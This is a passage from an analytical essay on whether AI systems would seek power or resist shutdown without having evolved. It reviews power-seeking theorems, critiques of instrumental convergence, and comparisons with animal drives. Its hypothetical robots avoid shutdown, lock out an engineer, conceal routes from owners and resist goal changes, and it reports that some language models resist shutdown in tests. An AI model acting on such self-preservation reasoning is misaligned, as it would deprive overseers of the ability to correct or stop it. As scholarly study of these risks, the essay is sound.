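These conditions apply to self-protection that comes from planning. A system that picked up the behaviour as a habit in training, or by imitation, might meet fewer of them.

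Boudry's chess engine, which does not resist a reboot just before checkmate, loosely meets the first condition because it chooses moves that raise its chance of winning. It fails the next three because its goal, as Boudry describes it in his Human Progress essay, is limited to one game or even one move, and it can neither represent a reboot nor prevent one. The question of cost therefore does not arise.

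Omohundro's robot also plays chess and did not evolve either, but he expects it to resist being unplugged. The two predictions are compatible because they are about different machines. Omohundro's robot has the goal of winning games in general, can predict what unplugging would do, and can reach the person about to unplug it.

Boudry recommends that designers keep the second condition from being met by giving an AI goals that hold only while it is running and that remain subject to further instructions. But whether such a goal gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown depends on its exact wording. A robot that scores itself on the total number of cups it delivers while running will score higher the longer it runs, whereas one that scores itself on cups per hour of running loses nothing by stopping if it expects its rate to stay the same.

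Boudry concludes that a robust drive for self-preservation appears "only under specific conditions". Drexler similarly limits instrumental convergence to systems that pursue final goals. In *The Resource Frame*, he criticises the habit of picturing a powerful AI as a single, unified agent.

They are right that the thesis is conditional, but the conditions may become common. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that a language model isn't very agentic by itself, but people can build it into a program that takes a user's objective, has the model plan how to meet it, carries out the plan and adjusts it along the way. Such agents can replace human labour, so he expects people to build more of them. Useful work can also require an agent to meet several of the conditions. For example, an agent that looks after a company's servers has to know what happens when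 a program stops and needs the power to stop and restart programs.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the dispute mathematically. They studied agents in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, where a reward function gives each state a number and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They then asked what optimal policies do across many reward functions.

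To count these systems, Turner and colleagues take one reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. In an invented example, a robot chooses whether to spend the rest of time in the kitchen, in the library, in the garden, or switched off. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to avoid shutdown. The proportions are the same for any four different numbers, so staying on is best under three quarters of the reward functions, although none of them includes a separate reward for survival.

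Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this minimum to three quarters for a toy environment and extended the approach to many decision-makers that are not optimal. The share can be much higher when staying on leaves more possibilities open. They suggest that if the video game Pac-Man kept its rules but had its scoring replaced by an arbitrary reward function, perhaps only one such function in a million would make it best to die at once.

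The shutdown theorem assumes most of the five conditions. An optimal policy already accounts for the effects of shutdown, and the environment contains a way to avoid it. The agent also maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so a one-off loss of reward from avoiding shutdown doesn't affect the average. By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next state has no general reason to prefer states that keep its options open.

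The result also depends on how the model divides the world into states. In the example, "off" is one state out of four. If the robot could instead be on or off in a clean, dirty or flooded kitchen, there would be three "on" states and three "off" states, and only half of the reward functions would favour staying on.

Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their method counts every shuffled reward function equally, although some are more likely than others in practice because designers try to choose good ones. They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged across reward functions. An agent can have plenty of this power without dominating anyone, and they say they do not yet understand when an agent that seeks it would take power away from others.

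On his website, TurnTrout, Turner later warned against treating a reward function as the agent's goal. The trained network may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. He also wrote that Russell, LeCun and the others should have debated in 2019 how likely it is, in a given environment, that power-seeking is optimal or that an agent learns it.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

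Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, discuss how the goal a system learns can differ from what it was rewarded for. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was equally consistent with a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

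Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They assume the agent learns one of these goals at random, then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

Their proof relies on the fact that training leaves the value of unseen states open. Take any compatible goal that makes shutdown the best choice, and swap the value of shutdown with the value of some state that the agent can visit again and again. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the swap affects only states the agent never saw. But the agent now avoids shutdown, since it can collect the high value repeatedly. If there are *n* states of this kind, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour carrying on. The share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least:

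*n* / (*n* + 1)

With nine such states, that is 90 per cent. This is a proof about a model, not an experiment, and Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions that they would like others to relax:

- The agent learns a goal at all.
- Chance decides which compatible goal it learns.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent gives enough weight to the distant future.
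- It cannot get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The assumption about chance matters most for a forecast, because training methods may favour some compatible goals over others, and counting the goals does not show which. The proof also requires that the agent never experienced this kind of shutdown in training. If developers regularly shut an agent down and train it to accept this, the value of shutdown can no longer be swapped freely, although the agent could still encounter an unfamiliar kind of shutdown later.

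The philosopher David Thorstad objects to how people use such results. His *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to them. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for an existential threat needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. The theorems can be correct without establishing it, because avoiding a "game over" state in a model is far short of disempowering humanity.

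### Why Gallow finds only even odds

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and grants for the sake of argument that her desires are random. He gives each way the world could turn out a number for how much she would like it. He favours no outcome over any other, and each number is independent of the rest. For any two plans she might follow, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if she survives under one and dies under the other.

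Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row. She tends to leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average of its possible results and so usually lies near the middle, while a sure result is more often the best option (and more often the worst). She also tends to keep her own desires and to make choices that give her more choices later. In one example, she is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day nine times in ten.

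This is the same arithmetic as in the robot and rooms example. Gallow still finds no general bias towards survival, because staying alive does not always bring more choices. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same two options again if she survives. An agent with a bias towards further choices will often prefer the roulette.

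The example shows that surviving doesn't always leave an agent with more choices. But it requires an unusual option that keeps Sia alive and leaves her nothing more to decide. In most situations, a living agent has more left to decide than a dead one. Gallow would answer that this depends on the particular decision. He mainly concludes that people should study actual AI systems and their desires instead of relying on abstract argument.

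Critics have also questioned Gallow's way of drawing desires at random. In an online discussion, he replied that he had chosen the most natural method he could think of, and asked what they would use instead. He himself doubts that an AI's desires would be random, since an AI trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire.

Clark's argument in *The Veto Variable* (2026) does not rely on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down before it finishes makes the goal less likely to be achieved, whatever other goals the agent might have had. But Clark concedes that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives only "an incentive, not a prediction". The argument also covers only agents that treat their goal as settled and can rank every pair of outcomes. Clark notes that one leading proposal for making AI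 accept shutdown, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, involves designing agents that leave some pairs unranked.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks the thesis contains an important truth, and uses decision trees to make it precise. He too assumes that we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. His agent might have any goal, is no more likely to favour one outcome than another, and prefers some outcomes to others. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes.

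A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything. An agent that survives, Tarsney says, could presumably get the same result as being destroyed by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Survival therefore never leaves it worse off and sometimes leaves it better off, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose survival.

A small example shows where Tarsney and Gallow disagree. If a robot is off, the office stays as it is. If the robot is on, it can leave the office as it is or make coffee. Half of all random agents prefer coffee and stay on. The other half prefer the office as it is, so they don't care whether they are on or off and toss a coin to decide. In total, three quarters of the agents stay on.

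Gallow would count "off" and "on but idle" as different outcomes, because an agent might care which of them happens. That makes three outcomes, and the robot has to be on for two of them. If each is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, two thirds of random agents stay on. Gallow would attribute the excess over one half to the extra choice, not to survival. If the robot could only sit idle when it was on, the odds would be even. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often survival brings extra choices.

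Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. Birthday candles are useful too, if an agent gives up nothing to get them, but nobody expects robots to collect them. Tarsney replies that his results also have some bearing on cases where gaining power has a downside, because an agent that values a more powerful position may take a risk to reach it. He admits that real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one option rarely offers everything the other does and more.

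Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can always predict which one an agent will prefer. His example has two kinds of power, and with four possible outcomes the numbers are:

| What the agent can do | Expected value if it dislikes only one outcome | Expected value if it likes only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
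| Raise one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

Here an outcome the agent likes is worth 1 and one it dislikes is worth 0. An agent that likes most outcomes prefers the power to rule one out, while an agent that likes few prefers the power to make one likely. We can't predict which power an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

The prediction is strongest for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would let it satisfy almost any goal. It is much weaker in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random. But he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about, so Gallow's even odds would not be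 very reassuring.

### The timing problem

Bostrom and Omohundro also expect agents to protect their goals, which would make an AI hard to correct. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require goal protection. An agent is irrational about means if it has a goal and fails to do what that goal requires. Suppose a robot that wants to make paperclips lets an engineer change its goal to making staples. Once it wants staples, making no paperclips is not a failure, because paperclips are no longer its goal. The robot never fails to do what its goal at the time requires.

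One reply is that the robot decides while it still wants paperclips, so if it scores each action by how many paperclips will result, letting the engineer in gets a low score. This is compatible with the timing argument, according to which keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and can be rational, but giving it up is not irrational. One participant in the online discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* considers an agent that thinks a certain result would be wrong. Such an agent may have a reason not to become one that pursues that result, but this is a moral reason, which the instrumental convergence thesis cannot assume.

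We can therefore infer little from the timing problem about what an AI will do. The bias Gallow describes towards keeping one's desires could exist even if rationality permits agents to change them. The argument is more useful to designers, since it suggests that an AI can accept correction without reasoning badly.

### Why people asked for coffee don't take everything

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has raised the more everyday objection that people asked to fetch coffee do not try to gather all the resources they can. Her example shows that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal without doing so. Turner and colleagues list her with LeCun, Zador and Pinker among those who suspect that worries about power-seeking come from imagining AI as human. Gallow gives a similar example in which Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be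 irrational because it would delay the milk.

One reply is that robbing a bank is a terrible way for people to get coffee because they have many other goals. A machine whose only goal was to get coffee would lack that restraint. Boudry says pursuing one objective at the expense of everything else would be stupid by most standards. But he also says intelligence is independent of goals, and if so, a machine could be extremely good at getting coffee while having no other goal.

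People also take the precautions an errand calls for, such as bringing money and looking before they cross the road. Those with larger aims often gather far more resources, as companies and states do. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that even a state can seek power without wiping out its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. Similarly, an AI might want power, but not strongly enough to destroy humanity to get it.

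Defenders of the thesis sometimes answer that acquiring resources would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that it would take them anyway. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as effort or lost time, which matter only to an agent that minds them. But the chance of failure depends on skill as well as desire, and greater capability could lower it.

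### What this means for the non-evolution argument

The non-evolution argument and the critiques of instrumental convergence both give reasons to doubt that AI will protect itself or seek power, but the critiques don't rely on evolution. Gallow's results depend on what an agent wants and which decision it faces, and Tarsney's depend on which outcomes it can bring about. Boudry's chess engine doesn't try to prevent being unplugged because its goal is narrow and it can only move pieces. Gallow's and Tarsney's calculations would give the same result for an evolved animal with the same desires, beliefs and options.

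Developers can also change an AI's goals and options without changing its origin. They could give a chess program the standing goal of winning as many games as possible, a model of its own power supply, and control over the building's electricity. The program would still not have evolved, but the reasons Boudry's engine does nothing to avoid being unplugged would no longer apply.

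## Which harmful human traits depend on natural selection?

Caution was useful to the forest-mapping robot, but courtship displays were not. The table below applies the same test of usefulness to eight traits that people fear in AI.

The last column lists what still needs a historical explanation after we set aside anything that would be useful for most goals. The entries are judgements, and some of the evolutionary explanations are better established than others.

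| Trait | Why selection favoured it | Does it serve aims unrelated to reproduction? | What is left that only history explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Dead animals have no more offspring | Yes, for most aims that take time | Terror, and a wish to live when no aim requires it |
| Acquisitiveness | Stores carried families through shortages, and wealth attracted mates and allies | Yes, as far as the aim can use more | Display, rivalry and never having enough |
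| Resistance to having one's values changed | People whom others could easily talk round neglected their own families' interests | Usually, if the aim lies in the future | Pride, and loyalty to the beliefs of one's group |
| Deception | It won food, mates and care | Yes, when others would interfere if they knew the truth | Lying to seem attractive or important |
| Dominance and status-seeking | High rank gave access to food and mates | Control often does, but rank helps only where others defer to it | Pleasure in rank for its own sake |
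| Revenge | It discouraged further attacks | Yes, if others will remember it and might attack again | Anger that lasts when there is nobody left to deter |
| Favouring kin and in-group | Relatives share genes, and group members return favours | Favouring allies does, but favouring relatives as such does not | Love for relatives who can give nothing back |
| Sexual jealousy | It protected paternity and a partner's help with the young | Hardly at all | Nearly all of it |

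Sexual jealousy is the easiest harmful trait to tie to natural selection. The usual explanation is that it evolved because it made a man less likely to raise another man's child and a woman less likely to lose her partner's help. An agent without offspring can't suffer either loss. A chatbot might have a reason to keep its user away from a rival chatbot, but the same reason would apply to anything else that took up the user's time, such as a book.

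### Acquisitiveness

Saving against a shortage makes sense for almost any aim. Suppose a machine keeps a remote lighthouse lit. It uses one lamp a month, and each monthly delivery has a one in ten chance of failing. With no spare lamps, one failed delivery puts the light out. With one spare, two deliveries in a row have to fail, which has a chance of one in a hundred. With five spares, the chance is one in a million. A sixth would make almost no difference, so the machine soon has a reason to stop saving lamps, just as the coffee robot has a reason to stop hiring helpers.

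People often go on accumulating long after that point. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) reviews research from psychology, economics and anthropology on whether people want money only for what it buys. Money is a useful test case because it is only about 3,000 years old. Lea and Webley consider that too short a time for an instinct for money to evolve. People who grew up without money also learn to use it quickly when they move somewhere that has it.

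Lea and Webley compare two explanations of why people want money. According to Tool Theory, people want it only because they can exchange it for other things. According to Drug Theory, money also sets off an evolved response without delivering the benefit the response evolved for, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar. They use "drug" as a metaphor for anything that motivates people in this way.

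Several findings are hard to explain if money is only a tool:

- People pay attention to the number on a payment as well as to what it will buy. A worker may welcome a 2 per cent rise when prices have gone up by 5 per cent.
- After Britain replaced the pound note with a coin in 1983, an experiment found that people spent the coins more quickly than the notes.
- Young adults in Britain thought money an unsuitable present for their mothers. People often find a book token more acceptable, although it buys only books.
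- Misers hoard money for its own sake, which Lea and Webley distinguish from saving for emergencies or investment.

Other findings favour Tool Theory. When a currency collapses, most people quickly lose interest in it, although a few keep the old notes. Lea and Webley conclude that Tool Theory is inadequate rather than wrong. They suggest that money acts on an evolved enjoyment of trading and on the liking for objects that children show in play.

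This second step is weaker. Lea and Webley admit that the findings could have different explanations, and that either metaphor could probably be stretched to cover all of them. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a commentary, objects that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to be of much use in understanding money. Some of the findings may also come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Correcting for inflation takes effort, and a machine that used a crude measure of wealth could also fail to do it.

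The desire for something beyond its usefulness may also come from learning. The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that money becomes rewarding because people repeatedly receive it with other rewards. Lea and Webley class his account as a Drug Theory, but a system that learns from rewards might acquire such a desire without having evolved. Their review therefore gives good evidence that people want money for more than what it buys, but much weaker evidence that natural selection explains this extra desire.

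The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand more to give up a thing they own than they would have paid to get it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted roughly twice as much for it as other students would pay. An agent that valued mugs only for drinking coffee would set about the same price whether it was buying or selling. It might ask for more if the mug was hard to replace, but ordinary mugs rarely are. Some have suggested that the effect arose because natural selection favoured animals that fought harder for what they already held. If so, there is no reason to expect an AI to share the effect unless its training produces something similar.

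Display, rivalry and insatiability are also specific to certain aims or circumstances. Display, for example, works only on an audience. A peacock's tail impresses peahens, and a bank's marble hall may reassure depositors, but an AI that nobody watches gains nothing from looking impressive.

Rivalry concerns how much one has compared with others. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that organisms evolved a drive to acquire as much as possible and keep it from others because they had to compete for resources. Suppose a robot needs steel for a bridge and can have either 100 tonnes while its neighbour gets 200, or 50 tonnes while its neighbour gets 25. The robot should take the 100, although a person who hates being poorer than the neighbour might take the 50. But if the robot and the neighbour will later bid for the same land, relative wealth matters to the robot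 too.

Natural selection may have made people hard to satisfy because it favours those who leave more offspring than others, and no fixed amount of wealth guarantees that. Even without natural selection, a machine could be impossible to satisfy if its goal had no upper limit, like the coffee robot's goal of as many cups as possible.

### Dominance in elephants, orangutans and humans

Zador and LeCun use other species to argue in Scientific American that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. They write that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies or matriarchs, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, although males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that the behaviour is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

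If these facts are right, not every very intelligent animal seeks high rank. A female elephant and her brother are both intelligent, so if only he fights for dominance, something other than intelligence must explain the difference.

The claim about hierarchies has good support in at least one population. De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2016), in *Fission–fusion Processes Weaken Dominance Networks Of Female Asian Elephants*, compared wild female Asian elephants with female African savannah elephants, whose hierarchies depend on age. They found that the Asian elephants' hierarchies were weak, and that younger females won against older ones more often than in the African species. They attribute this largely to food, because the Asian elephants lived in a richer habitat where groups could split up instead of competing. Both groups were female, so a difference between the sexes cannot explain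 the result.

Researchers could also have missed some signs of rank. One scientist told Mongabay (2016) that elephants may establish dominance through chemical signals, slight changes in posture or sounds too low for people to hear.

The claim about matriarchs is less secure. *Social Interactions in Two Groups of Zoo-Housed Adult Female Asian Elephants* says that a matriarch, usually the oldest female, leads groups of both Asian and African elephants. But it describes her as a source of social knowledge, and an animal can lead without bullying others if she knows, for example, where to find water.

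Females can still compete when their hierarchy is weak. Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, watched female Asian elephants in the Kabini grassland of southern India, which had about three times as much grass as the nearby forest. They recorded 92 encounters between clans, and 84 involved aggression or one side giving way. Researchers in an earlier study followed three clans in a neighbouring forest for three years and saw only one such contest.

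Gautam and Vidya think the rich grazing explains much of this difference, although crowding probably matters too. Within the grassland, contests depended more on how many clans were present than on how much grass there was. Females also had contests with members of their own clan, about as often as some primates do. These elephants were competing for control of food, which they could do with or without a settled order of rank.

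Female orangutans are sometimes aggressive too. White, Snaith and colleagues (2008), in *Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans*, report that females rarely compete directly, partly because they live mostly apart, but sometimes contest food. Marzec, Kunz and colleagues (2016), in *The dark side of the red ape*, describe lethal competition between females in which a male played a part.

Zador and LeCun also leave out other apes that do not fit their pattern. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* reports that researchers can rank the female chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. High-ranking females reproduce faster, probably because they feed in better areas. Female gorillas form very stable hierarchies.

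Testosterone is more convincing as part of the explanation for males. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants* explains that male Asian elephants go through a reproductive state called musth, which begins with a surge of male hormones. But a hormone is only one mechanism for producing competitive behaviour. An AI has no hormones, but it could still behave competitively through another mechanism, just as sonar produces sound without a larynx.

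*Rates of agonism among female primates* gives a more general explanation that animals are expected to fight mainly over valuable resources that some can keep from the rest. The females in these studies need food largely to raise young, but an agent with another aim could also gain from controlling a scarce resource.

An AI could gain control over others without caring about rank. People dammed a river in the early 1970s, and the Kabini grassland now appears each dry season when the reservoir recedes. The dam changed where hundreds of elephants feed, but people did not build it to gain rank over elephants. People who worry about AI mostly fear this kind of control, and we can learn little about it from the comparison of species.

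Rank is useful only among individuals who recognise it. A study of chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, *Social rank overrides environmental and community fluctuations in determining meat access*, suggests that rank may reduce fighting because the dominant female gets access before a conflict starts. A group of AI agents that often competed for the same computers might benefit from a similar rule about who goes first, even if none of them enjoyed being at the top.

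Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Even if that is true, an ambitious person of average intelligence is far more intelligent than an elephant. Humans could also differ in how much they seek power because of what else they want. For example, a brilliant mathematician may prefer doing mathematics to serving in parliament.

### Revenge as deterrence

Revenge can look pointless because it does not undo the harm. Its practical rationale is deterrence, which concerns the next attack. Suppose that a thief can take goods worth 10, and that the victim can then retaliate in a way that costs the thief 15 and the victim 4. If retaliation has probability *r*, the theft is worth:

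10 − 15*r*

The thief no longer gains from stealing when *r* is above two thirds. A victim who plans ahead will retaliate if this is likely to prevent even one more theft, because the victim loses 4 by retaliating and saves 10 by preventing a theft. The calculation does not depend on whether the victim evolved.

If the thief is leaving town for good and nobody else will hear of the theft, retaliating leaves the victim 4 worse off and achieves nothing. A victim who only calculates will let it go, and a thief who knows this can steal safely on the last day. Anger helps to prevent this, because people have a reason to leave someone alone if they know that person will hit back even at a loss. The person may then seldom have to do it. But anger also continues when it no longer deters anyone, as when somebody spends years hunting an old enemy in secret.

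Animals retaliate too. According to *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas*, a female gorilla is more likely to respond to another female's aggression with aggression than with submission. About 42 per cent of the aggression in the study went from lower-ranking to higher-ranking females. Retaliation makes an attack riskier for the attacker, but these figures do not show how many attacks it prevents.

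An AI could make its threats believable without anger, for example by publishing a rule that it always follows. People can already build weapons that return fire automatically, and these would keep firing even after deterrence had failed. So natural selection may be needed to explain the feeling of anger, but retaliation that no longer serves its purpose could have other sources.

Deterrence is also only one way to prevent harm. The victim could buy a better lock, and an attack does less harm to a machine that can restore itself from a backup. Revenge is therefore less widely useful than self-preservation, because it helps only an agent that others can hurt and recognise, and that has no easier way to protect itself.

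### Relatives, allies and lies

Selection can favour helping a relative at one's own expense because relatives carry copies of the same genes. The biologist William Hamilton expressed this as a rule. Selection favours the help when:

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so an animal can give up one offspring and still spread its genes if its sister gains more than two. An AI has no genes, so this gives it no reason to favour another AI. Two copies of a model might help each other because they have the same goal. Unlike the relatedness between siblings, that reason would disappear if someone gave one of them a different goal.

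Favouring members of one's group can be useful even without family ties. Lea and Webley describe the biologist Robert Trivers's account of reciprocal altruism, in which unrelated animals help each other because the recipient may later return the favour. Reciprocal altruism suits humans because they live long, are intelligent and stay in lasting groups. An agent with almost any aim could benefit from partners who return favours, but it would have no similar reason to prefer people who merely share its accent.

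Deception, too, is only partly about reproduction. Cuckoo chicks get other birds to feed them by gaping as the hosts' own chicks do, and some orchids spread their pollen by getting bumblebees to try to mate with them. Neither the chick nor the flower plans this; the tricks evolved because they helped cuckoos and orchids reproduce. But a robot also has a reason to hide its route, whatever it is carrying, if its owner would stop it on finding out.

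### Missing restraints

Natural selection also gave people many of the motives that restrain them from doing harm, such as pity, affection and the fear of getting hurt. Heylighen describes how evolved motives limit one another. He calls these motives "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for mechanisms inside an organism that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, which corrects the mistake without the animal having to die.

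Humans have many such mechanisms, and Heylighen argues that no single score combines them. Different mechanisms control behaviour in different situations. A hungry person eats without restraint and then, once less hungry, remembers wanting to lose weight. An animal approaching food may run away when it hears a twig crack. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency makes organisms more robust, because other motives usually counteract one that favours an extreme course of action.

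If an AI lacks the human love of rank because it did not evolve, the same reasoning suggests that it also lacks pity and other feelings that restrain people. Someone who wants to be rich may hold back because he is tired, misses his children, fears prison or feels sorry for the people he would ruin. Although an AI without love of rank could have fewer reasons than a human to seek power, it could also have fewer reasons to stop if it lacked these restraints.

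Heylighen thinks today's language models have no drive for survival or control, and that they have absorbed a wide range of human values from their training texts. In his view, a model asked to maximise the production of paperclips would not suggest making paperclips out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible answer. If he is right, imitation can replace some of the restraints that evolution gave humans. But people have also written a great deal about rivalry and revenge, so a model could learn those too.

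He also argues that a machine with only one goal could not cope with the real world. Chess alone allows about 30 moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns has about 30⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, more than any computer could examine. He infers that an intelligent agent needs values to judge what is relevant, and that a machine trying to remove every obstacle to its goal would never finish.

Chess programs are a problem for this argument. They estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win, which helps them ignore most moves, but these estimates all serve the single goal of winning. Heylighen is right that an agent needs some way of ignoring what does not matter, but that does not mean it needs values that would make it care about people. It also does not have to remove every obstacle, since removing the few that matter most may be enough.

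Evolved restraints are unreliable in humans, as Heylighen's own examples of wars, coups and poisonings show. Some restraint is also useful for almost any aim. A trader who wants only profit will usually keep his promises if his customers can go elsewhere or take him to court. But this reason depends on what other people can do to him, so it weakens as he becomes more powerful. A trader who cares about his customers has a reason to keep his promises even when they can't hurt him.

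## Does a drive derived from other goals behave like an evolved one?

A defender of the non-evolution argument can grant that an AI may have a reason to stay in operation and still see little danger in it. They can argue that a motive an AI derives from another goal is nothing like an instinct, so people could easily live with it or remove it. LeCun, Boudry, Drexler and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo each draw a different distinction between such a motive and an instinct.

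In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun wrote that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked how else anyone could explain why orangutans do not try to dominate each other. But orangutans live mostly apart, so they would gain little from dominating their neighbours. If orangutans have no use for dominance, their behaviour cannot show how strongly an instrumental goal drives an animal that has one.

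Human behavior provides better evidence for LeCun's view. Someone who knows that a bad tooth needs treatment may still put off the dentist for months because a hardwired fear overrides the instrumental goal of getting treated. But a machine without evolved fears would have no such fear to override its instrumental goals. LeCun's argument also relies on instrumental goals being fairly strong. He says that societies correct people's bad impulses through laws, which create subgoals such as "don't steal" in people who want to avoid punishment. If these subgoals can restrain greed and anger, a machine's subgoal of staying switched on could also be strong enough to affect its behavior.

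Boudry relies on a contrast between evolved drives, which hold in every context, and the narrow targets of programs. He acknowledges exceptions in nature, such as honeybees that die when they sting and male praying mantises that females eat after mating. His claim about programs is partly a recommendation to developers, who may not follow it. One reader of *What Does AI Want?* replied that agents with fairly coherent goals over long periods will arrive soon.

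Drexler distinguishes foundational drives, such as survival in animals, from contingent agency, which arises from particular conditions. In *The Resource Frame*, he adds that learning to win a game is different from learning to want to play it. He is right, because a reward need not become a goal. But "foundational" combines two claims, that a drive is central and that it is hard to remove. A motive that arose from particular conditions could also be hard to remove if many useful behaviours depended on it.

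Di Paolo's version, which he gave to Quanta Magazine, is that an AI would care about surviving only if it had a body organised in a similar way to a living thing's. He works in the enactive approach, which traces thinking back to the way living things keep themselves going. A cell makes its own parts, including its membrane, and must take in food through that membrane without falling apart. Because it can fail at this, things are good or bad for it. Di Paolo imagines a robot that loses any skill it stops practising but can overheat when it practises. If asked to go to Mars, this robot might answer, "That's too risky for me. You go."

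Engineers would have built Di Paolo's robot, so if he is right, something that did not evolve could care about its survival as much as an animal does. His view gives a reason to think that today's language models do not care about surviving, but it contradicts the claim that only evolved creatures can.

### Does it matter where the motive came from?

Russell replied to LeCun and Zador that the behaviour he feared did not require any of the feelings they proposed to leave out. Hinton likewise expects an intelligent agent to derive the goal of surviving from its other goals. The writer for Quanta Magazine concluded that Hinton cannot be right if the enactive view is correct, because on that view self-preservation has to be the core goal. That is an objection to saying that the machine cares, but a robot could lock the door to keep an engineer out without caring about anything in Di Paolo's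 sense.

Russell and Hinton are right that the robot's behaviour is what matters to the engineer outside the door. Similarly, a tenant who steals because he is behind with the rent can do the same damage to a house as a thief who enjoys stealing. But paying the rent would stop only the tenant, so someone who wants to prevent the next burglary needs to know which of them did it. The origin of a motive matters because it helps predict when the behaviour will stop and what would change it.

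### Comparing the two kinds of motive

The table compares an evolved drive with the motive of a planning agent that works out each time whether protecting itself would help it achieve its goals.

| | Evolved drive | Motive derived by planning | How secure is the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Varies with the drive and the danger | Never worth more than the goal it serves | The limit is secure for a consistent planner, but "much weaker" is conjecture |
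| When the goal has gone | Often continues | Stops | Secure, almost by definition |
| Satiation | A meal ends hunger, but wealth may not end the wish for wealth | Depends on the goal and the price of more | There is no general difference |
| Argument and instruction | Often resists both | Responds to facts that affect the goal | Secure for facts, but not for instructions |
| Removal | Survives in farm animals after thousands of years of breeding | Disappears if its reasons do | Conjecture for trained systems |

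Because of this limit on strength, a robot that values its mission above its own survival, and protects itself only for the sake of the mission, will go to Mars and guard its power supply once it gets there. Di Paolo's robot might refuse to go. The robot with the derived motive is more useful, but it could be more dangerous to anyone who tried to end the mission early.

LeCun was right that the coffee robot has no reason to protect itself after the delivery. Evolved drives don't depend on a further goal in this way. People who have never wanted children still fear death, although selection favoured that fear because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

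Satiation depends more on the particular goal than on whether the motive evolved. The coffee robot stopped hiring helpers at four, while a robot whose goal was as many cups as possible kept going. A derived motive for safety could even be harder to satisfy than an evolved one. A deer calms down after a wolf has left because it also has to eat. A planner with nothing else to do might keep reducing a tiny remaining risk, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Whether real AI systems would be this thorough is conjecture.

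A skydiver may stay terrified no matter what she learns about parachutes. But the coffee robot on its hundred-step errand would give up far less to avoid shutdown once it learned that another robot would probably finish the job. If it became convinced that the other robot was broken, its motive to avoid shutdown would strengthen again. The robot would follow an instruction to accept shutdown, however, only if obedience were part of its goal or helped to achieve it.

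Behaviour that changes with the situation is hard to interpret. Some language models resist shutdown in one test and comply in another, depending on the wording. A reply to a reader on the Human Progress newsletter treats this as a sign that the models have no overarching goal of staying alive. The variation is evidence against something like an instinct, but a motive derived from other goals would also vary with circumstances.

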